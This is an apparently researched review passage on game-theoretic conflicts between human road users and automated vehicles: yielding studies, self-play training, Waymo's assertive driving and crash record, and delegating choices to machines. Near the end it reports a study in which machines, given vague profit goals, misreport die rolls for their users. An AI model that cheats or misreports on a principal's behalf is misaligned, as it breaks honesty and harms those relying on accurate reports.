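In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how people respond to vehicles that give way in different ways. Fifty licensed drivers from New York, using a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset, each drove through 12 intersections with yield signs but no traffic lights. At each intersection, an automated vehicle matched the driver's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. One type of vehicle always slowed to a crawl before entering, one never gave way, and one decided whether to give way using a neural network trained on how human drivers had dealt with each other.

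*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) later reported counts of who went first. Neither side had a clear right of way in one of the four road layouts, so only the first column below includes that layout.

| Vehicle | Person went first, all trials | Person had right of way | Vehicle had right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
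| Always yields | 76% of 199 | 81% | 72% |
| Imitates human drivers | 58% of 200 | 69% | 45% |
| Never yields | 5% of 195 | 5% | 4% |

Nearly everyone gave way to the vehicle that never yielded, even when they had the right of way. Right of way made a clear difference with the vehicle that imitated people. It mattered less with the yielding vehicle, and most people went first whether or not they had it.

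Still, the yielding vehicle went first in almost a quarter of the trials. It kept creeping forward, and people couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One participant said, "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not". People reported more hesitation with it than with either of the others. They found the imitating vehicle the least stressful and the one that never yielded the most stressful, although some liked knowing exactly what the latter would do. A vehicle that is meant to give way therefore has to make this obvious, or people lose the time that its yielding was supposed to save them.

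Imitating people also means adopting their ideas about priority. If two cars arrive together at such an intersection, New York's rules give priority to the one on the right. Only four of the 50 participants mentioned this rule when asked how they decide, while 46 mentioned who arrived first. A vehicle that strictly followed the law would often surprise them.

Broaddus and colleagues used the recordings to build what they call response maps. For each type of vehicle and road layout, they fitted a formula that uses both cars' positions over three seconds to predict how hard the driver will brake or accelerate, allowing half a second for the driver to react. In one layout, drivers braked when a yielding or imitating vehicle crossed close in front of them, but when the vehicle was one that never yielded, they accelerated behind it because it would soon be out of the way. Response maps don't rely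 on Sadigh and colleagues' assumption that drivers respond as good planners would, but they cover only the situations in the data.

The experiment can't show whether people exploit a yielding vehicle. Participants received $15 however long they took, so going first earned them no extra money. The three vehicle types also looked identical and appeared in random order, which made it hard for participants to learn which one would give way. They reacted instead to how each vehicle moved.

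### Learning to drive through self-play

Unlike all these methods, self-play does not require researchers to describe how people decide. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it in a simulator called Gigaflow. Their agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days, with up to 150 agents sharing each simulated world.

One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, but each agent received only its own reward. It gained reward by reaching its goals and lost reward by colliding, running red lights or driving uncomfortably. The researchers gave each agent different weights for these, so some were cautious and a few would drive against the traffic. No agent could see another's weights, so none could safely assume the others would yield.

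These self-interested agents still learned to make room for each other. In one test, an accident blocked all but one of several motorway lanes. Early in training the agents crashed, and later only those on the right got through. After about 90 million kilometres of driving, every agent reliably merged past the accident in 100 runs. Nobody had told them to take turns or rewarded them for helping others. A crash also harms the agent that forces its way in, so waiting for a gap is often the best choice for that agent.

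With settings that favoured safety, the trained agents averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents in a simulation where the other traffic consisted of the same agents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also got record scores on three standard driving tests, where the other cars followed rules or recorded routes. No live human drivers took part in the simulation or the tests.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real vehicle. Their agents scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. In one failure, much like the encounter at the broken-down truck, the agent pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both braked in time to avoid a crash, but then neither did anything to resolve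 the standoff. The oncoming car followed a fixed program, so it had not learned the agent's habits.

Agents trained through self-play still face the trade-off in Sequential Chicken between making progress and avoiding a crash. They earn 0.25 points for reaching the next waypoint, which takes about five seconds. An agent with the strongest aversion to crashes loses about one point in a slow collision, as much as it earns from 20 seconds of progress, plus everything it could have earned afterwards. Someone has to choose these values, and they affect how assertively the vehicle drives.

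#### Adding human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe driving as a mixed-motive game and warn that pure self-play can produce "alien" conventions. To prevent this, they keep the self-play policy close to a small model that imitates recorded drivers, much like the method that worked in Diplomacy. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger imitation model for the same purpose.

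Cornelisse and colleagues found that using just 30 minutes of recorded driving reduced the vehicle's rate of at-fault collisions among replayed human traffic from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. A system that learned by imitation from 52 days of recordings had a rate of 1.6 per cent. However, using the 30 minutes of recordings also made the vehicle leave the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenarios instead of 0.6.

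The human drivers in this test were recordings, which follow the same path whatever the vehicle does. Such a test favours caution, because a recorded driver will hit a vehicle that edges into a gap a real driver would have opened for it. It also can't show whether real drivers would learn to take advantage of a vehicle that always holds back.

Self-play is nevertheless spreading. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different rewards and ways of moving for each, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains vehicles directly on simulated images. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a vehicle to a new city without recordings of local drivers. A key challenge, according to the paper, is keeping the vehicle's behaviour human-like.

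Companies also use self-play. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, uses it to rehearse driving, which it calls "a rolling negotiation with other drivers". A separate safety layer then checks every possible path for collisions before the lorry takes one. How assertively the lorry can drive depends on this layer as well as on its training. If the layer rejects every path that relies on another driver slowing down, the lorry will give way however assertively it was trained to drive.

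## Whether road users take advantage of automated vehicles

An automated vehicle that always gives way gets stuck only if people learn to push ahead of it. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies cities and transport, predicted in 2016 that pedestrians would do so. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he writes that pedestrians on most streets today wait for cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated vehicle is never drunk or distracted, and it follows the law, so a pedestrian can cross "with impunity" as long as the vehicle has room to brake. For a passenger, he wrote, the ride would be like driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

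The prediction holds only if people can recognise an automated vehicle, trust it to see them and stop, and care about going first. They must also face no other penalty, such as a fine or disapproval from onlookers.

Some of the behavior Millard-Ball predicted would not be unfair to anyone. A pedestrian who walks onto a zebra crossing in front of an automated vehicle is using a right that the law already gives her but human drivers often deny her. But a driver who goes out of turn at a stop sign because the other car has nobody at the wheel unfairly delays that car's passenger, whose turn it was to go.

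### Shuttles in two Norwegian cities

Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic*, tested the prediction on two bus routes in Norway, where small automated shuttles ran at no more than 18 km/h with a safety steward on board. They interviewed 516 people, mostly pedestrians, in the streets of Kongsberg, a town of about 22,000, and 549 people, mostly cyclists, in Oslo. In each place they did one round of interviews before the shuttles started and three afterwards.

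They modelled these encounters as a game called Leader. It differs from Chicken only in that a player would rather yield alone than have both sides yield, because if both stop, they still have to work out who goes. In either game, a player who is sure the other will yield does best to go first. The researchers therefore expected people to be cautious at first and to start pushing ahead after two or three months. They thought a third phase might follow, in which people came to see the shuttle as a weak road user that it would be wrong to bully.

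Most people said they gave way to the shuttle, and most agreed that one should not force it to stop. Pedestrians in Kongsberg did not become less considerate over time, and away from zebra crossings they reported yielding more often in September than in June.

Only the Oslo cyclists changed in the predicted direction. Their average rating of how often they yielded, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), fell from 6.7 in June to 4.3 in September, and the share who said they never yielded rose from 3 to 30 per cent. They also agreed more often that they crossed in front of the shuttle because they knew it would stop.

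Only 32 cyclists answered in June, so the 3 per cent behind this apparently large change is one person. Across eight questions, two differences between this group's June and September answers were significant (*p* = 0.014 and 0.044), but neither would survive a standard correction for eight tests.

Bjørnskau and colleagues offer several reasons why the prediction did so poorly. The most persuasive is that people didn't fully trust the shuttle. Between 15 and 25 per cent were unsure that it would stop, and this share did not fall with experience. They had good reason to doubt it, since video from Oslo showed that the shuttle often failed to yield when the rules required it to. Bjørnskau and colleagues also cite a supporting experiment by Şahin and colleagues (2022), in which pedestrians gave way less when told that the vehicles would always yield. If this explanation is right, road users will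 take more advantage of vehicles that yield reliably than they did of these shuttles.

Alternatively, many of these people may not have been playing Leader or Chicken at all. Pedestrians in a shared street step around each other all day without counting it as a loss, and they may mind stepping around a slow bus just as little. Differences between the two places could also explain the results. The Oslo shuttle ran during rush hour, so commuters had more chances to learn how it behaved. Kongsberg is small enough for a rude pedestrian to be recognised, and its residents are proud of its technology companies. Some people there told an interviewer that it was not acceptable to be negative about new technology, so they may have described themselves as more patient than they were.

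### What drivers do in surveys and simulators

Drivers may behave differently from pedestrians, since a car protects them and they are usually in more of a hurry. Zhang, Awad and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic*, asked drivers in an online survey what they would do in various traffic situations. Some were games of Chicken, and others were public-goods games, in which each driver can give something up to benefit everyone on the road. The researchers varied whether the other vehicle was automated, whether it drove aggressively or conservatively, and how much time the driver had to decide.

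Drivers defected more against vehicles with a conservative style, especially in Chicken and when the vehicle was automated. Automation by itself mattered less, and only people who described their own driving style as moderate defected more because the other vehicle was automated. Defecting more against conservative vehicles fits the logic of Chicken, but the drivers were responding to imagined encounters, in which they risked neither a crash nor a delay.

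*Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a driving simulator, which is somewhat closer to real driving, and also found that drivers were more likely to exploit conservative automated vehicles. When travelling side by side with an aggressive automated vehicle, people drove more passively, but their manoeuvres were riskier and left less time to avoid a collision. An aggressive vehicle may therefore win more of these encounters but also make them more dangerous.

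### How often a lane change is a dilemma

These studies all put people in situations chosen because interests conflict. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, examined how often ordinary lane changes involve such a conflict. They used recordings published by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars track every vehicle around them. Of the 7,636 usable lane changes, 533 were made by a Waymo car, and in another 1,706 a different vehicle moved into the lane ahead of a Waymo car.

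A recording shows how drivers moved but not what they wanted, so the researchers had to infer the payoffs:

1. An algorithm sorted the cars changing lane into two groups according to how they moved, and did the same for the cars behind. The researchers called gentle lane changes cooperative and abrupt ones defecting. A car behind counted as cooperative if it belonged to the group that slowed down.
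2. They assumed that each driver's payoffs depended on eleven features of the traffic just before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps. They set the payoff for mutual defection at zero.
3. They adjusted the weight of each feature until the model's predictions best matched what the drivers had done. The model assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose what pays them more, given what the other driver will probably do.
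4. For each lane change, they used the fitted payoffs to check the conditions for a social dilemma set out at the start, including greed and fear.

They did this separately for each driver, because the two can be in different games. Adding up their results for all pairs of vehicles gives:

| Game | For the car changing lane | For the car behind |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Stag Hunt | 180 | 413 |
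| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| No social dilemma | 7,367 | 6,788 |

About 4 per cent of the 7,636 lane changes were a dilemma for the car changing lane, and 11 per cent were a dilemma for the car behind. Only 33 were a dilemma for both cars, all of them between human drivers. The game of chicken, which most theorists of automated driving use, was rare.

The counts also show little sign that people exploit Waymo's cars. Human drivers entered a lane gently 61 per cent of the time when the car behind them was a Waymo and 57 per cent of the time when it was human-driven. They made room for 32 per cent of the Waymo cars that moved in front of them and 25 per cent of the human-driven cars that did so. However, the traffic may have differed between these groups, and a car slowing for a red light could also count as cooperative.

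A more serious reason not to conclude that Chicken is rare on the road is that Chung and colleagues studied only lane changes that drivers completed. Their data leave out the driver who signals, sees the car behind close the gap and gives up, although this is just the kind of dispute that Chicken describes. They also left out intersections, where disputes over priority are common. A similar study at the broken-down truck would include the cars that got through but not the drivers who wanted to go first and had to back down.

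The inferred payoffs are also uncertain. On lane changes not used to fit the model, it correctly predicted both drivers' behaviour about half the time, compared with 40 per cent for always guessing the most common combination. Chung and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of a method rather than a source of conclusions about traffic, because Waymo's recordings contain inaccuracies. They had examined these inaccuracies with others in a separate study.

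Even so, the study gives reason not to treat all driving as a dilemma. Most completed lane changes seem to involve little conflict, and a vehicle that defended itself against exploitation in all of them would annoy many people who weren't trying to exploit it. The disputes that matter probably occur mostly in places such as narrow gaps, crowded merges and junctions without lights. Researchers would learn more by recording failed attempts there than by counting more smooth lane changes.

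### Whether drivers cut in closer

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from the same collection of recordings. They measured the gap that drivers left when moving in front of another vehicle, which was a Waymo car in 706 cases and driven by a person in 3,172. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.6 metres in front of human drivers. The difference was nearly as large when they compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds (7.5 against 9.3 metres).

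They suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they know won't contest the gap, or may have learned that it brakes smoothly, so a shorter gap is safe. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and a driver could well have both in mind.

The most dangerous cut-ins, with gaps under five metres, were rarer in front of Waymo cars than in front of human drivers (9 per cent against 14 per cent). In 91 per cent of cases, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car behind it, so the gap was not shrinking. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the higher speed of these drivers as a sign that they expected the Waymo car to accommodate them, but a faster car in front is also less of a problem for the one behind. Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h after a cut-in and human drivers by 1.4 km/h, so if people are exploiting the Waymo cars, they are slowing them only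 slightly.

Two figures also cast doubt on the measurements. For Waymo cars, the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is more than the median gap at its start. This is impossible if both figures measure what the researchers say they do. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the two-metre difference justifies further investigation but can't be used to measure how much people take advantage of automated vehicles.

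### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo has more experience than anyone with automated vehicles that are too polite. Its cars used to wait for everyone, but in 2025 they began to drive more like people. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars that started rolling at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had finished crossing. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that by December the company was openly describing the driving style it wanted as "confidently assertive".

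Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told Bindley that the change was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He said, for example, that Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck blocking a lane, as a person would. The company has also argued that assertive cars blend in and are easier to predict, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

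Neither reason for Waymo's decision is that people were bullying the cars; the comparison to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him is Bindley's own. A car can hold up traffic by hesitating behind a parked truck even if nobody exploits it, so the decision does not confirm Millard-Ball's prediction.

Some people do take advantage of automated vehicles. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver explains that she goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she knows the car will stop. Other Austin residents in the article think the cars have become more aggressive. In San Francisco, a man told Bindley that a Waymo car had accelerated as soon as he was past its front bumper, and police in nearby San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. Yet readers were still telling Axios, in *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*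 (2026), about cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles. These stories are evidence that all of this happens, but not of how often, and people are more likely to post a video of a strange encounter than of a dull one.

#### School buses

The best-documented failures to give way involve school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall for a software defect that could make its cars slow down or stop for such a bus and then drive past it. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents known to the regulator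 happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that the problem continued but not that the update achieved nothing, because Waymo's cars were also driving many more miles by then. The regulator has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so there is no basis for blaming the assertive driving style rather than a failure to interpret the scene correctly.

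### The crash record

The latest independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. After excluding incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, it found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher. But the comparison covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, before anyone reported the change in style.

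According to Waymo's own more recent figures, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. Millard-Ball's prediction depends on pedestrians trusting the cars, and these figures give them good reason to.

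Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that Waymo's cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag in their first 96 million miles, up to June 2025, a rate of 0.35 per million miles. Waymo's later figures imply a total of about 80 by June 2026, which means a rate of about 0.26 per million miles between those dates. This rough comparison suggests that the rate fell as the cars became more assertive. It doesn't show that assertiveness made them safer, because Waymo also changed much else in its software that year and drove in a different mix of places. The driving style also changed gradually, with no clear starting date.

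Crash figures can't show how much people exploit automated cars. If a driver cuts in front of a Waymo car and it brakes in time, its passenger arrives later but the crash count stays the same. A study of exploitation would have to record how often people go when it is the car's turn and how many seconds the car loses, then compare that with what happens to human drivers on the same streets. Waymo's cameras probably capture everything such a study would need.

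The record rules out the most extreme version of the prediction, in which people make it impossible for automated vehicles to operate. Waymo's cars have driven 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the company says it could not have expanded there with its old style of driving, so a milder version of the prediction may have been right.

### Who gains from each remedy

One way to stop people from taking advantage of automated vehicles is to make them harder to recognise. Chung and colleagues cite a field experiment in which drivers following an automated vehicle treated it differently only when they could see that it was automated. Recognition doesn't always make people bolder, though. In a small case study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some drivers identified the automated car by its colour, while others judged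 vehicles by how they drove. Five of 13 said they responded by taking the initiative, and seven became more cautious.

People would give way to a disguised automated vehicle because they fear human drivers. The pedestrian from the previous section steps out only if the chance that the car won't brake is below one in a million. If human drivers fail to brake one time in 10,000, automated vehicles never do, and she can't tell them apart, she will wait as long as more than one car in a hundred has a human driver. Disguise could therefore work for a long time, and it would benefit passengers and the companies that carry them. But the pedestrian would wait for cars that would have stopped for her, and she would lose information she might need for her safety, such as whether there is a driver whose eye she can catch.

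Assertive driving benefits much the same people, as well as those stuck behind the car. How much it disadvantages others depends on what the car is assertive about. Setting off promptly when its turn comes at a four-way stop disadvantages no one, and other drivers no longer have to guess whether the car is waiting for them. But a car that edges towards a pedestrian who is still on the crossing gains a second by imposing on someone who has the right of way. Police also need some way to issue penalties when a car drives too assertively. When Bindley wrote her report, officers in California could not cite a car without a driver, though a new law was about to change that.

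Cities could instead fine people who push ahead. A fine can deter people even if they are unlikely to get one. If a pedestrian values her time at $20 an hour, saving three seconds is worth less than two cents to her, and a $100 fine outweighs that once the chance of getting it exceeds one in 6,000. Automated vehicles could make such fines easy to impose because they film everyone who steps in front of them, but many people would object to being policed through a taxi company's cameras. Millard-Ball also describes a harsher version, in which planners remove crossings and put fences along the pavement. This would give passengers a faster ride but make pedestrians walk further.

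Enforcement is easiest to defend when the person pushing ahead breaks a rule that protects others, as the driver in Austin does. It is much harder to defend when pedestrians are only using their right of way, or on streets where the rules already favour cars.

The remaining option is to accept that pedestrians will gain priority, at least in city centres. Planners could give more streets over to walking and have automated vehicles drop people off at the edge, which Millard-Ball presents as an opportunity. People who walk, cycle or live on those streets would benefit most. Passengers would lose time, and some might go back to driving themselves because pedestrians are warier of human drivers, an outcome Millard-Ball foresees in Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. People who can't walk far would also lose access to some places unless the city still let vehicles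 take them to the door.

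## When a machine decides for one of two people

Sometimes the conflict is between two people, and a machine makes part of the decision for one or both of them. For example, two people may meet at the broken-down truck, each driving a car that brakes or steers automatically when a crash is close. Or one of two people dividing money may let a language model choose for her.

The machine can change the payoffs, for example by making a head-on crash impossible. It can also remove the need to pay attention to the other person, or let people choose earlier and more calmly, as when a driver sets the car's behaviour at home instead of in traffic. One of these changes can increase cooperation while another reduces it.

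### Robot cars on a narrow road

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people in the United States drove small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. They controlled the cars from home over the internet, using a camera on each car. Each pair played ten rounds. Each driver's bonus started at $1.50 every round and fell to nothing over 30 seconds, and drivers who crashed got nothing. Drivers could avoid the other car by swerving off the road, but this cut their speed by 75 per cent.

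Some pairs got only a warning when they came close. In other pairs, both cars also automatically stopped once, which gave the drivers time to sort out who should go first. In a third group, both cars automatically swerved off the road at the last moment, and a fourth group had both the stop and the swerve. Half the pairs in each group could send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

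In the researchers' payoff table, *b* is the value of an unobstructed run, *c* is the payoff lost by swerving by hand, and *a* (their *c* with a star) is the payoff lost by swerving automatically.

| Your payoff | Other drives straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You drive straight | 0 without automatic steering, *b* − *a* with it | *b* |
| You swerve | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Suppose *b* is 100, *c* is 40 and *a* is 30. Without automatic steering, a driver does best to swerve if the other drives straight (60 points instead of 0) and to drive straight if the other swerves (100 instead of 60). This is the game of Chicken, except that a driver who swerves gets 60 whether or not the other swerves too. Drivers who take turns swerving average 80 points each, and drivers who both swerve get 60 each.

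With automatic steering, driving straight is better whatever the other driver does (70 or 100, compared with 60 for swerving). Shirado and colleagues call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single round doesn't quite fit the definition, because drivers who both go straight get 70 each, more than if both swerve. But the dilemma appears over two rounds if each driver has one turn to give way:

| Total over two rounds | Red gives way on its turn | Red never gives way |
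|---|---|---|
| Blue gives way on its turn | 160, 160 | 130, 170 |
| Blue never gives way | 170, 130 | 140, 140 |

Each driver gains 10 points by refusing to give way, whatever the other does, but if both refuse they get 140 instead of 160. This dilemma exists as long as an automatic swerve loses a driver fewer points than swerving by hand, but more than half as many. If it loses less than half as many, both do best by always driving straight, so there is no dilemma.

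### What happened to turn-taking

Without assistance or messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6 per cent of rounds. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6 per cent. Automatic steering cut it to 4.7 per cent because both cars nearly always swerved, so neither used the road where they met.

Without assistance or messages, 10.7 per cent of rounds ended in a crash. Automatic steering significantly reduced crashes, though drivers could still hit the other car from the side as they returned to the road. Automatic braking made no significant difference.

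The drivers' best arrangement was to take turns giving way, but few managed this without messages.

| Assistance | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages | How often drivers sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

To start taking turns, one driver has to swerve early enough for the other to notice and stay on the road. The other then has to swerve in the next round. Drivers with automatic steering approached each other faster and seldom swerved before the warning, so they rarely took the first step. Messages were also visible only while the sender's car was in view, which at that speed was often too late. Drivers with automatic steering sent and received a message only 5.3 per cent of the time.

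Each figure comes from only 15 pairs, so a few pairs can change it a lot. For example, 24.7 per cent is 37 rounds, and four pairs who took turns throughout the game could account for all of them. The finding that none of the 30 pairs with automatic steering took turns is more convincing.

Losing turn-taking didn't reduce these drivers' earnings. Among pairs with messages, drivers earned 65 cents a round with automatic steering and 56 cents without assistance. Drivers with automatic steering even earned more than those in other groups who took turns. This suggests that an automatic swerve reduced earnings so little that drivers faced little or no dilemma, though differences in speed make the comparison inexact.

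Shirado and colleagues call drivers' lower earnings without assistance a "surcharge" for the opportunity to reciprocate. But drivers didn't choose to pay it, because the researchers assigned the systems at random. There is some evidence that drivers valued more than money, since they were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver gave way, regardless of their own earnings.

### Whether the drivers became more selfish

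The researchers also calculated each driver's social value orientation from how they drove. The share of choices that scored as purely self-interested (an angle close to zero) rose from 13.6 per cent without assistance to 79.3 per cent with automatic steering. But the calculation doesn't count an automatic swerve as helping, because the driver didn't intend to help anyone. So drivers who left the steering to the car score as self-interested even if they cared about the other driver as much as before.

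The pairs with both systems provide a better test. Their cars stopped and then left the road at a crawl, so an automatic swerve cost more than swerving by hand, and taking turns paid best. Without messages, these drivers gave way about as often as those with automatic braking alone. But they rarely took turns, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once the machine prevents a crash, people stop seeing the encounter as a problem they have to solve together. That may be right, but failing to agree also cost these drivers less than a crash would have, so they had less to gain from agreeing.

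In another 30 pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round. When it came on, drivers soon began giving way less. When it went off, they didn't give way significantly more in the remaining five rounds, or significantly change their speed, timing or how often they sent messages.

Shirado and colleagues conclude that the harm to reciprocity outlasts the system, but five rounds are too few to show how long it lasts. The pairs who lost automatic steering had started with it, so they had never formed a habit of taking turns. Their behaviour shows that such a habit doesn't form quickly after a bad start. To test whether an established habit recovers, researchers would have to let pairs start without the system, switch it on and then switch it off again.

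Both drivers in a pair always had the same system, but drivers on real roads often don't. Suppose only Blue's car steers automatically. With the payoffs above, Red can safely drive straight every time, because Blue's car will swerve. Red then gets 100 and Blue gets 70. Automatic steering protects Blue from a crash but puts Blue in the same weak bargaining position as an automated vehicle that always brakes.

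A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared the robot cars with virtual cars on an ordinary screen. The 240 participants knew which kind they were driving. The table shows the results without automatic steering.

| Cars and messages | Rounds with a crash | Rounds with turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
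| Virtual, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Virtual, with messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Real, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Real, with messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

Messages helped people take turns mainly when the cars were real. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either the real or the virtual setting. One participant with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while another without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road." The two versions had the same rules and payoffs, so the follow-up shows that the effect of automatic steering doesn't depend on physical cars, but not that it would occur in a different kind of conflict.

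### Programming a car in advance

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, who had earlier studied guilt about exploiting machines, found a much more encouraging effect in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Their participants either made their own choices during a simulated drive or programmed an automated vehicle to make them. The dilemma was whether to turn on the air conditioning, which makes the person in the car more comfortable but uses energy at everyone's expense. People were significantly more likely to turn it off when programming the vehicle, however selfish or selfless they rated themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*

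In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch explains that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect more selfishness, but they found the reverse. They think this is because people focus less on immediate personal rewards when they write a program. For example, someone deciding beforehand may also think about the shared cost, while someone already sitting in a hot car thinks about the heat.

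The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that the study had 1,225 participants, and Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* summarises its five experiments. People still cooperated more through the vehicle when they could reprogram it during the interaction, so being unable to change their minds can't be the whole explanation. They also adjusted their programs to how others behaved. The effect appeared again in an abstract dilemma without cars.

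The machine may not be necessary. In another study by de Melo, people were as fair when they specified in advance what they would do in each situation as when they programmed a machine (cited in Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*).

#### Why the two results differ

The programmers in de Melo's experiments still had to decide whether to cooperate, and delegating the choice didn't change what anyone would gain or lose. Automatic steering let drivers avoid deciding who should give way, and it removed the risk of a head-on crash, which had given them a reason to decide. It also acted only in the last moment of each encounter, so it gave them no chance to think about the conflict beforehand.

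The results are therefore compatible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. A direct test would let Shirado's drivers program in advance when their cars should give way, with the same payoffs.

Programming in advance might not make drivers more cooperative in a game of Chicken. A program that saves energy protects its owner from temptation, but one that visibly refuses to give way can force the other driver to yield. A calm driver planning ahead may see this advantage more clearly than one in a hurry.

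Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied advance commitment in a game where selfish play could leave everyone with nothing. Six players each started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing what remained. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, 13 of 15 when they chose ready-made programs to play for them, and seven of eight when they customised a program.

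With so few groups, chance could easily explain the difference. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues plausibly suggest that a program keeps its owner from giving in to temptation during the game or reacting too strongly when someone else contributes too little. They also cite negotiation studies in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are. So programming an agent in advance doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and the kind of conflict seems to matter.

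#### Exact rules and vague goals

People may also be less honest when they don't have to tell a machine precisely what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten private die rolls, paying them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75 per cent asked for honesty if they had to write an exact rule for each roll, 50 per cent if they chose examples for training the machine, and 15 per cent if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

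The last figure partly reflects the researchers' method, because they counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest. But the overall pattern was the same when they measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the true ones. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat or having to see themselves as cheats.

The die-roll task has no second player with interests of their own, so it can't show how people would treat an opponent, though a later experiment on tax evasion did include harm to others. The die-roll task still suggests that de Melo's result may not extend to commercial products. A passenger who would never write a rule telling a car to cut in front of cyclists might still select a "fast" mode that has the same effect.

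### When ChatGPT decides for the other person

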